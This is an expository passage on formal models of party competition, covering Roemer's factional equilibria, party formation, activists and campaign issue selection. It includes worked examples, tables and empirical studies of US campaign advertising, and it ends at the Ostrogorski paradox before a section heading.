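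Roemer's alternative divides each party into three factions. Opportunists want the best chance of winning. Militants want a platform as close as possible to the party's ideal point, whether or not it wins, because they see the election as a chance to publicise the party's views and change voters' minds for the future. Reformists, like Wittman's parties, want the best expected policy. Roemer finds similar groups in Carl Schorske's history of the German Social Democratic Party in the early twentieth century, where officials wanted to win elections, trade union leaders wanted reforms, and radicals wanted to spread the message.

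Let π(t₁, t₂) be the probability that party 1 wins when the platforms are t₁ and t₂, and let v₁(t) be the value of platform t to party 1's militants. The pair (t₁, t₂) is a party-unanimity Nash equilibrium if party 1 has no other platform s for which

π(s, t₂) ≥ π(t₁, t₂) and v₁(s) ≥ v₁(t₁)

with at least one of the two inequalities strict, and party 2 has no such platform either, given its own militants' values and its own chance of winning. In other words, a platform stands unless the party can change it in a way that helps one of the two factions and does not hurt the other.

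This definition leaves out the reformists because they agree whenever the others do. Party 1's expected utility is v₁(t₂) + π × (v₁(t₁) − v₁(t₂)). If the party has some chance of winning and prefers its own platform to its rival's, a change that raises π or v₁(t₁) without lowering the other raises expected utility.

A party of this kind cannot rank every pair of platforms. If one platform is more likely to win and another is closer to the militants' ideal, the party as a whole prefers neither. Roemer points out that the same definition fits a united party that knows which of two platforms is more likely to win and which it likes better, but cannot weigh one consideration against the other.

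To see how this produces equilibria, suppose that the only platforms available in the town are the three from the earlier majority cycle: (2, 0), (1.5, 0.5) and (2.5, 1.8). Each loses to the next and the last loses to the first, so two parties that wanted only to win would never settle. Now suppose that each party also has militants, who want (0, 0) in P and (2, 3) in Q and prefer platforms closer to that point. P's militants rank (1.5, 0.5) first, (2, 0) second and (2.5, 1.8) last. Q's rank (2.5, 1.8) first, (1.5, 0.5) second and (2, 0) last. The table shows the winner for each pair of platforms and any party whose opportunists and militants would agree to change its platform.

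| P offers | Q offers (2, 0) | Q offers (1.5, 0.5) | Q offers (2.5, 1.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **(2, 0)** | tie; both change | Q wins; P changes | P wins; **neither changes** |
| **(1.5, 0.5)** | P wins; Q changes | tie; Q changes | Q wins; **neither changes** |
| **(2.5, 1.8)** | Q wins; P changes | P wins; Q changes | tie; P changes |

Two pairs of positions are equilibria. In the first, P offers (1.5, 0.5) and Q offers (2.5, 1.8). P's opportunists would like to switch to (2, 0) and win, but its militants refuse because (1.5, 0.5) is their favourite position. In the second, P offers (2, 0) and Q still offers (2.5, 1.8). Q's opportunists would like to switch to (1.5, 0.5), but its militants refuse. The cycle stops at both pairs because the losing party's militants would rather lose than take the next step.

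Both equilibria in the example depend on the rule that all three factions must agree to change a platform. If two were enough, as a critic who finds unanimity too demanding might propose, the reformists would side with the opportunists each time, and the example would have no equilibrium. Roemer proves that any equilibrium under the two-out-of-three rule would also be an equilibrium between Wittman's policy-motivated parties, so the rule brings back the problem Roemer set out to solve.

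### Too many equilibria

Requiring unanimity makes platforms hard to change, so there can be many equilibria. On the harbour issue, with the median between 4 and 6, any pair of platforms on opposite sides of 5 is an equilibrium as long as P's is no lower than 0, Q's is no higher than 10, and both parties have some chance of winning. In each party, the opportunists want to move inwards and the militants want to move outwards, so they can't agree on a change. Roemer concedes that this equilibrium concept is useless for prediction on a single issue, but this doesn't trouble him much because he thinks politics rarely has only one issue.

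With n issues, a pair of platforms consists of 2n numbers, and the equilibria usually form a two-dimensional surface however large n is. On four issues, for example, they are a two-dimensional surface in a space of eight dimensions. The two free dimensions correspond to the balance of power inside each party. Under a concavity condition, Roemer shows, each party in such an equilibrium acts as if its factions had bargained their way to the platform t that maximises

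π(t, t₂)^α × (v₁(t) − v₁(t₂))^β

where α and β are the bargaining strengths of the opportunists and militants. Equal strengths give the same platforms as Wittman's model, which are 4 and 6 on the harbour issue. If the opportunists are twice as strong as the militants in both parties, the platforms are 4.5 and 5.5, and if the militants are twice as strong, they are 3 and 7. Roemer's defence of the multiplicity is that outsiders seldom know how a party's factions bargain, so a theory should not pretend to.

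He also considers a two-issue case where voters' ideal points fill a disc evenly, and concludes that both platforms must lie on the line between the parties' ideal points. That is right only if the line passes through the centre. Suppose the centre is (5, 5), P's ideal point is (2, 3) and Q's is (8, 3). If the parties offer (3, 3) and (7, 3), they tie, but P can move to (2.97, 3.2), which is nearer both to its militants' ideal and to the centre. The platforms (3.5, 4) and (6.5, 4), each halfway between a party's ideal point and the centre, are an equilibrium. Any other platform that P's militants like at least as well is further from the centre than Q's, and so gets less than half the vote.

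A trivial equilibrium always exists in which both parties offer their militants' ideal points, because the militants will veto any change. In 2001 Roemer doubted that anyone would find interesting conditions guaranteeing an equilibrium in which the opportunists also had some influence. Yoshihara (2008), in *On the General Existence of Pure Strategy Political Competition Equilibrium*, found such conditions, including enough uncertainty about how people will vote, a sufficiently varied electorate, and party preferences with a single peak. Together, the conditions guarantee an equilibrium in which both parties depart from their militants' ideal and their platforms differ. Yoshihara acknowledges that it would be better to derive the factions' bargaining strengths than to leave them open, but expects that doing so would make existence harder to prove.

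The concept has been useful for questions that need at least two dimensions. Roemer (1998), in *The Democratic political economy of progressive income taxation*, used it to ask why parties of both the left and the right tend to propose progressive taxes. A single tax rate cannot represent the choice between progressive and regressive schedules, so the model needs two dimensions, and the ordinary game then usually has no equilibrium. In the equilibria with factions, both parties propose progressive schedules.

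### Parties as a way of making promises

Roemer's basic model of factions takes the parties and their ideal points as given, though elsewhere in his book he derives parties' preferences from those of the citizens. Levy (2004), in *A model of political parties*, starts with politicians who have no party and argues that forming one could give them credibility. Voters expect a politician who stands alone to carry out her own ideal policy, so she can offer nothing else. A party can commit to any policy in the Pareto set of its members, meaning any policy that could not be changed without making at least one of them worse off. If a party has two members who judge policies by straight-line distance from their ideal points, this set is the line between those points.

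Suppose the town has three groups of voters, with 30% at (0, 0), 30% at (4, 0) and 40% at (2, 3), and one politician from each. If all three stand alone, the politician at (2, 3) wins with 40% of the vote. She also wins if one of the others withdraws, because that politician's voters are nearer to her than to the remaining rival. But if the politicians at (0, 0) and (4, 0) form a party, they can offer (2, 0). Both their groups prefer this to (2, 3), because it is 2 units from them and (2, 3) is 3.6 units away, so the party wins with 60%. Neither member wants to leave, because the party would then break up and the policy would return to (2, 3).

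The same manoeuvre fails when there is only one issue. Suppose the three groups want the harbour at 2, 4 and 9, and no group has a majority. The politicians at 2 and 9 could form a party, but they could not find a compromise that both prefer to 4, because any move from 4 that pleases one displeases the other. The politician at 4 would not join either of them to get a different policy, because she can get 4 without a party. Levy proves that parties have no effect on the policies offered in equilibrium when there is one issue. When there are several, two groups on opposite sides of one issue may agree about another, and a party lets them trade.

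Dhillon (2003), in *Political Parties and Coalition Formation*, describes the structure of an earlier version of the model. For every possible division of the politicians into parties, the parties choose platforms and voters vote sincerely. A division is stable if no members want to break away, taking into account any further splits that would follow. In one case, the groups' preferences depend on straight-line distance, and one group's ideal policy would beat all the others and be the only equilibrium without parties. Parties then matter if the ideal points of N groups span N − 1 dimensions, as those of three groups do when they do not lie on one line.

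The stability test allows parties to split but not to merge or poach one another's members. In the town, the politician at (2, 3) would have good reason to make one of her opponents a better offer. Levy also assumes that parties can keep their promises, without explaining what stops the winners from breaking them. Dhillon compares the model with others in which politicians form parties for reasons unrelated to commitment, such as sharing the costs of standing for election.

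### Activists

A party's position may also depend on people who never stand for office. *A Downsian Spatial Model with Party Activism* (Aldrich 1983) models people deciding whether to become active in one of two parties, much as other spatial models treat the decision to vote. *Ideological externalities, social pressures, and political parties* (Glazer 2009) summarises the mechanism: people may join the party whose activists are closer to their own views. This shifts the average position of its members, which affects who joins next.

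For example, suppose residents are spread evenly from 0 to 10 on the harbour issue, and each joins the nearer party if the average position of its activists is within 2 units of her own. If the averages start at 4 for P and 6 for Q, the residents between 2 and 5 join P, and its average falls to 3.5. The people between 1.5 and 5 now want to belong, which lowers the average to 3.25, and it keeps falling towards 3. Q's average rises towards 7 in the same way. The parties end up 4 units apart, although no one set out to separate them and no leader chose either position.

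*Choosing a Champion* adds an election to this process. Activists choose which party to join, if any, each party's members elect a candidate, and the median voter decides the general election. The candidates' personal appeal is somewhat uncertain. Members care about winning as well as policy, yet in equilibrium they vote for the candidate they like best, so each candidate stands at the median of her party. Unless the uncertainty vanishes, the candidates take different positions and the median voter belongs to neither party.

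Miller and Schofield (2003), in *Activists and Partisan Realignment in the United States*, consider candidates who want to win and need activists to do it. Activists supply money and labour, which make a candidate more attractive to all voters, but they supply less to a candidate whose position they dislike. Take the simple probabilistic model, in which the equilibrium is the voters' mean position, and suppose that the average voter is at (5, 5) and a candidate's activists are at (2, 8). If moving away from the activists loses her half as many votes as moving the same squared distance away from the voters, her best platform is the weighted average (4, 6).

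In Miller and Schofield's account, activists care about different issues. If one group cares almost entirely about the harbour and another about cars, a candidate can give each group what it wants on its own issue without losing much support from the other. She can also appeal to activists on an issue that her rival has neglected. Such moves may change who belongs to which party, which is how Miller and Schofield explain realignments in American politics. Her choice is harder if both groups hold strong, opposite views on one issue. Schofield and Miller (2007) conclude in *Elections and Activist Coalitions in the United States* that the Republican Party's success depended on balancing the opposed demands of economic and social conservatives.

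In 2008 Miller and Schofield predicted that American parties would move further apart on social issues and closer together on economic ones. *Activists and Conflict Extension in American Party Politics* (Layman, Carsey and colleagues, 2010) disputes the idea that a new conflict has to displace an old one. Its surveys of delegates to the national conventions show that delegates from the two parties had moved apart on several kinds of issue at once. One reason was that activists who stayed in a party brought their views on other issues into line with those of its candidates. This effect cannot occur in the models above, where activists influence candidates but keep their own ideal points.

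Activists can also try to change voters' positions. *Competing Activists* (Böttcher, Montealegre and colleagues, 2019) models people who occupy nine positions on a line and drift at random between neighbouring ones. Two rival activists each choose a position to target, where they make people more likely to drift towards their own side. If the activists are equally strong, both target the centre and cancel each other out. If one is moderately stronger, no pure equilibrium exists, because the weaker activist does best by targeting the same position as the stronger one, who does best by targeting a different one. With strengths of 0.13 and 0.10, their best responses cycle between the centre and the position next to it. According to the model's formulas, the share of people at the centre is 11% when both activists target it, and would settle at about 6% if the stronger one kept targeting the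 position next to it.

### Who decides

These models give different answers to the question of who chooses a party's position.

| Model | Who settles the position | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Wittman | A leadership with one set of policy aims | Its estimate of where the median lies |
| Roemer | Factions that can each block a change | Their relative bargaining strength |
| Levy | Politicians who agree to a joint platform | Any member's option of leaving |
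| Aldrich | Everyone who joins | How far the party is from potential members |
| Miller and Schofield | A candidate who needs activists | How many votes the activists' help is worth |

Most of these models can produce parties with different platforms, so observing that real parties differ does little to help choose between them. How parties respond to a change in public opinion is more informative. Suppose the range of possible medians on the harbour issue moves up by half a unit, to between 4.5 and 6.5. Wittman's parties would move from 4 and 6 to 4.5 and 6.5. In Roemer's model, platforms of 4 and 6 would still be an equilibrium, because P's militants would refuse to follow the voters and Q's opportunists would refuse to give up their new advantage. A candidate with the activists described above would move by a third of a unit if the average voter moved by half a unit. A party like Aldrich's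 would change its position only if its members changed their minds or different people joined.

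## Choosing which issues to talk about

In the models so far, parties compete by choosing positions. A party whose platform is fixed can still change the result by choosing what to talk about. Suppose that P stays at (3, 4) and Q at (7, 8), so P wants an earlier harbour and fewer car-free streets than Q does. The residents fall into four groups:

| Share of residents | Preferred party on the harbour | Preferred party on cars |
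|---|---|---|
| 30% | P | P |
| 30% | P | Q |
| 10% | Q | P |
| 30% | Q | Q |

The first and last groups vote the same way whatever the campaign is about. The other 40% prefer one party on the harbour and the other on cars. If their two preferences are equally strong, then under the weighted-distance rule they vote on whichever issue matters more to them. P wins 60–40 if that issue is the harbour, and Q wins 60–40 if it is cars.

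Now let each party spend its whole campaign on one issue. If both pick the same issue, it comes to matter more. If they pick different ones, the two issues matter equally and the torn residents split evenly. P's share of the vote is then:

| | Q talks about the harbour | Q talks about cars |
|---|---|---|
| **P talks about the harbour** | 60% | 50% |
| **P talks about cars** | 50% | 40% |

Whatever the other party does, P does better by talking about the harbour and Q does better by talking about cars, so in the only equilibrium they never discuss the same subject.

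The example assumes that there are two parties and that talk only changes the weights. Any vote that P gains is then a vote that Q loses, so extra attention to an issue can't help both of them. The argument works even if one party doesn't have a majority on any issue. If 70% of residents preferred P on the harbour and 55% preferred it on cars, Q would lose either way, but it would still talk about cars because it loses by less there.

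### Heresthetics, priming and ownership

The political scientist William Riker coined the word heresthetics for the art of winning by rearranging the choice people face, without changing their preferences. One way to do this is to shift attention from one issue to another. Psychologists call the effect on voters priming. According to *Electoral Competition through Issue Selection*, by Aragonès, Castanheira and Giani, priming happens because people recall an issue more easily if the media emphasise it, and give more weight in their judgements to issues they recall easily. Shaki, Aumann and Kraus (2025), in *Voter Priming Campaigns*, cite a study that found clear evidence of priming in six US national elections.

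In 2009 Gabriel Lenz disputed that evidence, arguing that much apparent priming is learning. People find out from a campaign where the parties stand, and then adopt the view of the party they already prefer. In the town, a campaign about cars might lead P's supporters to want more cars in the old quarter. A pollster would then find that opinions about cars predicted votes better than before, although nobody had changed their vote. If most apparent priming is of this kind, P and Q have much less to gain from choosing their subject than the example suggests.

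Riker drew two rules from his study of the campaign over ratifying the US Constitution. Under the dominance principle, when one side is winning the argument on an issue, the other side stops talking about it. Under the dispersion principle, when neither side is winning, both stop. So at most one side talks about each issue. In the town, only P would talk about the harbour and only Q would talk about cars. If residents were split evenly over where to put a new library, neither party would gain from mentioning it.

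These rules don't explain what gives a side an advantage. Ian Budge and Dennis Farlie in 1983, and John Petrocik in 1996, attributed it to reputation. A party "owns" an issue if voters trust it more than its rivals to handle that issue. In the example, P's advantage on the harbour comes instead from its position, which residents could prefer while doubting that P could run a harbour.

Reputations change slowly, so ownership theory implies that parties should seldom change which issues they talk about from one election to the next. But Aragonès and colleagues point out that in the 2000 presidential campaign the Republicans ran many more advertisements about education than the Democrats did, although voters usually associated the issue with the Democrats. Petrocik and his co-authors acknowledged that ownership could not explain this. Aragonès and colleagues attribute the Republicans' emphasis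 on education to their new proposal on schools, which was popular in polls even among Democrats.

In a January 2008 poll, 60% of American voters called illegal immigration important or very important, yet neither presidential candidate emphasized it. Both had supported the same bipartisan bill, so neither had an advantage on the issue to advertise. This fits the dispersion principle, although it is easy to find a reason for candidates' silence after a campaign is over.

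### When talk only shifts attention

Aragonès and colleagues built a model in which a party can earn an advantage before advertising it. There are two parties and three issues. Each party owns one issue, and nobody owns the third. First, the parties choose how good a proposal to develop on every issue. A proposal of quality q costs q²/θ, where θ is greater than 1 on the party's own issue and equal to 1 on its rival's. If θ is 3, the owner can match any rival proposal at a third of the cost. Next, the parties see all the proposals, and each divides the same amount of campaign time among the issues. Finally, people vote. All of them prefer better proposals, but they weigh the issues differently, and the campaign changes a voter's weight on an issue to

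β × (the issue's share of campaign time) + (1 − β) × (her original weight)

where β measures the strength of priming. Each party wants the largest possible vote share, net of what its proposals cost.

The parties finish their proposals before they campaign. Each then spends all its time on the issue where its lead is largest or, if it has no lead, where it is least far behind. Riker's rules therefore hold for what the parties say, but their choice of which issues to invest in is less straightforward.

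If the parties specialise, each develops a proposal on its own issue that is θ times as good as its rival's, the vote splits evenly, and neither mentions the third issue. Stronger priming draws attention away from that issue, so both parties invest less in it. But voters who have heard the same campaign also weigh the issues more similarly, so a small improvement in any proposal can win over many of them at once. Each party therefore invests more in both of the issues they discuss, including the one its rival owns, and still gets only half the vote.

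When priming is strong enough, half the vote no longer justifies the investment, and a party would do better to develop no proposals. But that can't be an equilibrium either, because its rival could then win with almost no investment, and the party could beat the rival by investing slightly more. The model then has only mixed equilibria, in which the parties randomise over how much to invest in every issue and, on average, invest as much as their votes are worth. Politicians who are better at directing attention can thus end up working on issues they would rather ignore.

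Weak priming can also prevent the parties from specialising, because each party's lead on its own issue is then so small that the rival can easily overtake it. Without the third issue, Aragonès and colleagues' two conditions imply that the parties can specialise only if θ is at least 4.2 when β is 0, 3 when β is a third, and 7 when β is a half. When β is 0.6 or more, no value of θ is enough.

Voters in that model agree about what a good proposal is, whereas Dragu and Fan (2023), in *Polarization and Issue Selection in Electoral Campaigns*, consider issues on which voters disagree. Two parties have fixed positions on two issues, and voters' ideal points are normally distributed. The parties simultaneously decide how much advertising to buy on each issue, at a rising cost, and an issue's weight depends on its share of total advertising. Each party maximises its vote share minus its costs.

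Dragu and Fan prove that the parties never advertise the same issue in a pure equilibrium. P buys another advertisement about the harbour only if it expects to gain votes from it. Q loses votes from the same advertisement, so it would do better to cut any spending of its own on the harbour. Neither party advertises both issues, because advertising one draws attention away from the other.

They also examine which issues parties choose. Suppose that P and Q both want the harbour to close at nine, while residents disagree strongly over whether it should close at dusk or stay open all night. Neither party will spend anything on the harbour, because making residents care more about it would give them no reason to prefer either party. Now suppose that almost everyone wants the old quarter to be car-free, and that Q is closer to this view than P. Q will advertise the issue, although voters hardly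 disagree about it. In a later version, *The politics of polarization*, Dragu and Fan infer that a policy can stay off the agenda even when most citizens want it changed, provided the parties agree on it.

A party that is behind has a further reason to choose divisive issues. In this model, a party's vote share depends on its average lead among voters divided by the standard deviation of that lead. A party whose average lead equals one standard deviation gets 84% of the vote. If the standard deviation doubles and the average lead stays the same, it gets 69%. So if P has the same average lead on two issues, Q would rather compete on the one where voters' preferences between the parties are more spread out. Dragu and Fan show that, when the leads are equal, P never advertises the more divisive issue in equilibrium while Q advertises the other one. Their results describe pure equilibria, which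 they can guarantee exist only if the cost of advertising rises steeply enough.

With three or more parties, two of them can gain from the same issue at the expense of a third. Shaki and colleagues analyse a game with any number of parties and issues. A voter's score for a party on an issue is the probability that she would vote for that party if no other issue mattered. Each party has a budget, and money spent on an issue raises its salience in proportion to the amount. The probability that a voter chooses a party is the average of her scores for it, weighted by the salience of each issue.

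Suppose that parties P, Q and R would get 45%, 45% and 10% of the vote if only the harbour mattered, and 20%, 20% and 60% if only cars mattered. P and Q should both spend everything on the harbour, and R should spend everything on cars. P and Q would appear to be debating the harbour with each other, but each would be talking about it to take votes from R.

Shaki and colleagues prove that when parties want the largest share of the vote, this game always has a pure equilibrium, and no party can do better by dividing its budget than by putting it all into its best issue. With two parties, an equilibrium in which each spends on a single issue always exists, and a fast algorithm finds one. With more parties, their method tries every combination of issues the parties might fund, so its running time can grow exponentially with the number of parties and issues.

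Parties that mainly want to come first are harder to analyse. Suppose a party gets the most votes by spending everything on the harbour, but can beat its strongest rival only if it spends something on cars, however little. Spending one coin on cars is better than spending none, half a coin is better than one, and any smaller amount is better still. The party has no best way to divide its budget, so the game has no equilibrium. If parties care only about winning, a best response always exists, but some equilibria are odd. In one example, three parties all spend their money on the issue that favours one of them, because the other two could not stop it from winning.

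Shaki and colleagues acknowledge that real candidates usually spread their money over several issues. They suspect that each party in their model spends on only one because the hundredth advertisement raises an issue's salience as much as the first. Diminishing returns might lead parties to spread their spending, but would not lead two parties to advertise on the same issue. In Dragu and Fan's model, advertising has rising costs, and the parties still never advertise on the same issue.

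### When talk also informs

Two rivals can have a reason to address the same issue if campaigning informs voters about the candidates' competence. Egorov (2015), in *Single-Issue Campaigns and Multidimensional Politics*, models two candidates who differ in competence on the economy and on foreign policy. Each competence is a number from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and only the candidate knows it. One candidate picks an issue to campaign on, and the other sees this choice before picking hers. If they pick the same issue, they check each other's statements and voters learn exactly how competent both are on it. If they pick different issues, voters learn how competent each candidate is on her chosen issue with probability μ, and otherwise learn only which issues the candidates picked. Voters prefer the candidate with the higher expected total competence across the two issues.

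The second candidate has to reply on the same issue only if μ is a half or less. Suppose the first candidate chose the economy, and voters think the worst of anyone who changes the subject. The second candidate with the most to gain from changing it has a competence of 0 on the economy and 1 on foreign policy. If she talks about the economy, voters learn that her competence there is 0 and assume she is average on foreign policy, which gives her a total of 0.5. If she talks about foreign policy, voters believe her with probability μ and credit her with a total of 1. Otherwise they credit her with 0, so her expected total is μ. When μ is a half or less, she gains nothing by changing the subject, so she and every other second candidate reply on the economy.

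When μ is above a half, some candidates change the subject, and voters can no longer assume that doing so is a sign of incompetence. In the only equilibrium, the first candidate picks the issue she is better at. A second candidate who is much better at one issue picks that one. If she is about equally good at both, she stays on the first candidate's issue if she is strong and changes the subject if she is weak. Overall, the two are more likely to campaign on different issues than on the same one. The probability that they campaign on different issues is highest, at about 58%, when μ is 0.8.

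(When μ is a half or less there are also equilibria in which the second candidate replies only if her competence on the chosen issue is above some cutoff. Egorov sets these aside because they leave voters less well informed.)

Egorov assumes that voters learn more when candidates discuss the same issue, but there is some evidence against this. An article published by LSE (2014) reports research on all the advertisements that the presidential candidates aired in the 2000 and 2004 general elections. The research found that candidates who discussed the same issue were as likely to harm voters as to help them. People with little interest in politics seemed to get confused and were more easily misled by candidates' false claims.

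In *The Revelation Incentive for Issue Engagement in Campaigns* (Basu and Knowles, 2025), when a party emphasises an issue, more voters come to care about it and more voters learn where the party stands. The second effect matters because the voters are ambiguity averse, meaning that they judge a party whose position they don't know as if it held the worst one possible. A voter who cares about the harbour and has heard only from P on it will vote for P, however little she likes what P proposes.

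In their model, any number of parties with fixed positions each divide a campaign among any number of issues. Suppose there are J parties and K issues, a share π of voters start out focused on a given issue, and a share ψ of voters who know every party's position prefer a given party on it. In the simplest version, the value to the party of emphasising the issue is proportional to the sum of two terms:

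revelation: (1 − 1/J) × [(1 − γ)²π + γ(1 − γ)/K]

salience: (γ²/K) × (ψ − the party's average ψ, weighting each issue by its π)

Here γ lies between 0 and 1. It is high when voters readily notice campaigns about issues they did not previously care about, and would probably learn the parties' positions anyway. The salience term is positive on issues where the party is more popular than usual and negative on the rest. This is the incentive in the town example. The revelation term doesn't contain ψ. A party gains by explaining an unpopular position, because the minority who share it would otherwise not know whom to vote for. The gain is larger when more voters already care about the issue.

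In their numerical examples there are two parties, each with the more popular position on one of two issues, and 70% of fully informed voters agree with it there. At the start, 70% of voters are focused on the first issue. The percentages are shares of each party's campaign:

| | Party 1, first issue | Party 1, second issue | Party 2, first issue | Party 2, second issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.3 | 73% | 27% | 66% | 34% |
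| γ = 0.7 | 100% | 0% | 22% | 78% |

When γ is low, party 2 spends two thirds of its campaign on an issue where most voters agree with its opponent. When γ is high, the two parties mostly campaign on different issues, as in Riker's account.

Neither term depends on what the other party does, so each party has a single best campaign whatever its rivals choose. Parties in this model talk about the same issue only because the same voters care about it, whereas in Egorov's model the second candidate responds to the first.

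Ambiguity aversion is a strong assumption, and the simplest version of the model also assumes that each voter sees at most one campaign, by one party on one issue. Basu and Knowles relaxed each assumption in computer calculations with two parties and two issues. When voters formed ordinary expectations about unknown positions, the parties' emphases barely changed unless a party's position was fairly extreme. The emphases also remained similar when voters could see several campaigns.

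### Do rivals talk past each other?

Sigelman and Buell (2004), in *Avoidance or Engagement?*, found that the two sides in American presidential campaigns usually emphasised much the same issues, despite observers' long-standing complaint that candidates avoid each other's subjects. They used a large database of statements by the major-party candidates and their spokespeople in every election from 1960 to 2000. Basu and Knowles, citing this study, put the average overlap at 75.3%, which they interpret as the share of the time that the candidates spoke on the same issue.

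Studies of other elections had similar results. *An Examination of Issue Convergence in Candidate Television Advertising* (2006) covers US Senate campaigns from 1998 to 2002 and reports more engagement than earlier research had. Basu and Knowles describe a study by John Sides of the 1998 midterm elections, in which Republicans and Democrats gave similar amounts of advertising time to Social Security, the environment, jobs and Medicare, although many more voters trusted the Democrats on all four. Ownership still makes some difference, since party manifestos in 17 countries gave about twice as much space to issues the party owned as to other issues.

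Minozzi (2012), in *Conditions for Dialogue and Dominance in Political Campaigns*, suggested that each theory was right about different issues. If voters hardly care about an issue, the weaker party can safely leave it to its owner. If they care a great deal, silence is more dangerous the further behind the party is, so greater ownership should lead both parties to discuss the issue. Minozzi tested this on television advertisements in 245 races for the US House of Representatives in 2000, 2002 and 2004. In competitive races, greater ownership went with more convergence on highly salient issues, but not on issues of low salience.

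How much rivals seem to engage depends heavily on how researchers measure it. Suppose two candidates have equal budgets, and one spends 70% on the harbour and 30% on cars, while the other does the reverse. Minozzi's score for an issue is one minus the ratio of the gap between the candidates' shares to the sum of those shares, which is 0.6 for each issue here. The Ruzicka index divides the sum of the smaller shares on each issue by the sum of the larger ones, which gives 60/140, or 0.43. If both candidates split their money evenly over the campaign, but each week one talks only about the harbour and the other only about cars, both measures are 1 for the whole campaign and 0 for each week.

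Anderson, Ciliberto and Leyden (2024), in *Dialogue in Political Advertising*, addressed this problem with data on broadcast television advertisements in US House and Senate races from 2012 to 2020. They grouped the issues into themes and compared the candidates' choices over whole races and over two-week periods. The two parties' national totals overlapped clearly, but candidates in individual races overlapped much less, especially over two-week periods. On average, the candidates' advertising was nearly half as similar as it would have been if they had picked themes at random, and Anderson and colleagues conclude that candidates deliberately avoid each other's themes.

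This is compatible with Sigelman and Buell's result. Two presidential campaigns that both spread their statements over the economy, defence and a dozen other standard subjects will have a similar mix of issues over several months, even if neither replies to the other. The 75.3% figure has no random benchmark, so it can't show whether the candidates sought out or avoided each other's issues. The two studies also cover different offices and different kinds of communication.

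A common expectation is that candidates in close races engage more. Anderson and colleagues show with a simple game that this need not follow. Two candidates each pick one of two themes, A or B. If they pick the same theme, the favourite wins with probability q. If they differ, whoever picked A wins with probability p. The only pure equilibrium has both candidates on the same theme, and it exists only if q lies between p and 1 − p. Otherwise the favourite tries to match the underdog's theme, the underdog tries to avoid it, and both must randomise, as in Matching Pennies. For example:

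| q | p | Favourite wins | Same theme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.60 | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| 0.55 | 0.60 | 55% | 100% |
| 0.55 | 0.52 | 52.9% | 42% |

The third race is the closest, but its candidates share a theme much less often than those in the second. In the real races, though, closer contests had more similar advertising, mainly because candidates in lopsided races often did not advertise at all. The themes of those who did advertise explained less of the difference.

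### Which models fit

| Model | What talk does | Can two rivals share an issue? | Can one party address several issues? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aragonès and colleagues | Shifts attention to proposals already made | No | No |
| Dragu and Fan | Shifts attention | No | No |
| Shaki and colleagues | Shifts attention | Yes, with three or more parties | Yes, but it gains nothing by it |
| Egorov | Reveals competence | Yes | In an extension, at a cost |
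| Basu and Knowles | Shifts attention and reveals positions | Yes | Yes |

Rivals do talk about the same issues, even in the data of Anderson and colleagues, so no two-party model in which talk only shifts attention can be literally right. Dragu and Fan (2016) defended such models by proposing that an issue in the model corresponds to one aspect of an issue in the data. P might talk about noise from the harbour and Q about jobs there, and a researcher would code both as "harbour". Consistent with this, Sides found that candidates who talk about a rival's issue frame it to suit themselves. But as Basu and Knowles object, this defence doesn't explain why rivals overlap more on issues that voters already care about.

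Basu and Knowles list five regularities that a model should reproduce: parties favour issues on which they have an advantage, address some on which they don't, discuss several issues, share many of these with their rivals, and overlap most on the salient ones. They find that only their own model and a 2020 model by Philipp Denter reproduce all five. In Denter's model, campaigning on an issue also improves voters' opinion of how well the candidate would handle it. Egorov's basic model fails their test because it treats the two issues as equally important, but in one of his extensions candidates are more likely to campaign on the issue that matters more to voters.

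The model of Basu and Knowles reproduces the five patterns, but this is only modest evidence for it, because they designed it to do so. The model also makes a more specific prediction that, if voters' priorities harden as an election approaches, parties should begin with their own issues and finish with the issues voters already care about. Henrik Seeberg found this sequence among Danish parties, but it does not favour revelation over persuasion, since a party also has more reason to improve its reputation on issues that already matter to voters. Basu and Knowles accept that separating the two explanations will take further evidence. One possible test is whether voters who see a party's advertisements on an unpopular issue learn its position or form a better opinion of the party.

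Anderson and colleagues extended their game to include ownership. The extended game implies that stronger ownership produces more overlap, because the stronger candidate advertises more on the weaker one's issue. They measured ownership with a survey of voting-age Americans, rather than inferring it from the advertisements, and found that overlap did rise with ownership. This is the opposite of what the dominance principle implies, but it agrees with Minozzi's result for salient issues.

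None of the vote-maximising models fits the outside groups that also buy political advertising in the United States. Their advertisements overlapped much less than the candidates' own in theme, channel and time of day. Anderson and colleagues suggest that such a group may have aims other than winning the race, such as raising money for a single cause. It would then keep advertising its issue even when this reduced its preferred candidate's vote.

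## Voters, bundled issues and polarisation

A voter choosing between two parties can pick only one of two packages of positions, however many issues the election covers. Three yes/no issues allow eight different sets of opinions, so most voters have to accept a package they partly dislike. How much this matters depends on how voters' opinions on different issues are related.

### One vote for a whole package

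Suppose parties X and Y take opposite positions on the harbour, cars and a new library. Five residents weigh the issues equally, and each votes for the party she agrees with on at least two. The table shows which party each resident agrees with on each issue.

| Resident | Harbour | Cars | Library | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Y | X | X | X |
| 2 | X | Y | X | X |
| 3 | X | X | Y | X |
| 4 | Y | Y | Y | Y |
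| 5 | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| **Majority** | Y, 3–2 | Y, 3–2 | Y, 3–2 | X, 3–2 |

X wins, although a majority prefers Y's position on each issue. This is the Ostrogorski paradox, named after the Russian political scientist Moisey Ostrogorsky. The earlier example of a majority platform that loses used the same pattern of opinions. The paradox arises because a resident who agrees with X on two of the three issues counts for as much as one who agrees with Y on all three, so X can win even though nine of the residents' fifteen opinions favour Y.

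Y already agrees with the majority on every issue, so it can't gain by moving closer to majority opinion. It would do better to adopt X's unpopular position on the harbour. Residents 2 and 3 would then be indifferent between the parties, and Y would have two certain votes to X's one.

The majorities on the issues can be larger than 3–2. If slightly more than half of the voters each side with X on two of the three issues, and everyone else sides with Y on all three, Y's positions can each have the support of almost two thirds of voters. With many issues, this share can approach three quarters, because X's voters need to agree with X on only just over half of the issues.

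If each of the five residents chose a side on every issue by tossing a coin, a complete reversal like this would occur in about one election in 270. Mbih and Valeu (2016) use coin tossing as one of two assumptions when they calculate how often the paradox arises with three issues. Milder mismatches are much more common. With coin tosses, the majorities on the three issues would favour different parties in three elections out of four, and the winning party would then disagree with the majority on at least one issue.

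The example also depends on the residents weighing the issues equally. If resident 1 cared mainly about the harbour, she would vote for Y, and Y would win. A single vote can't show what a person thinks about each issue, but it does depend on how much each issue matters to her.

### Minorities that vote on one issue

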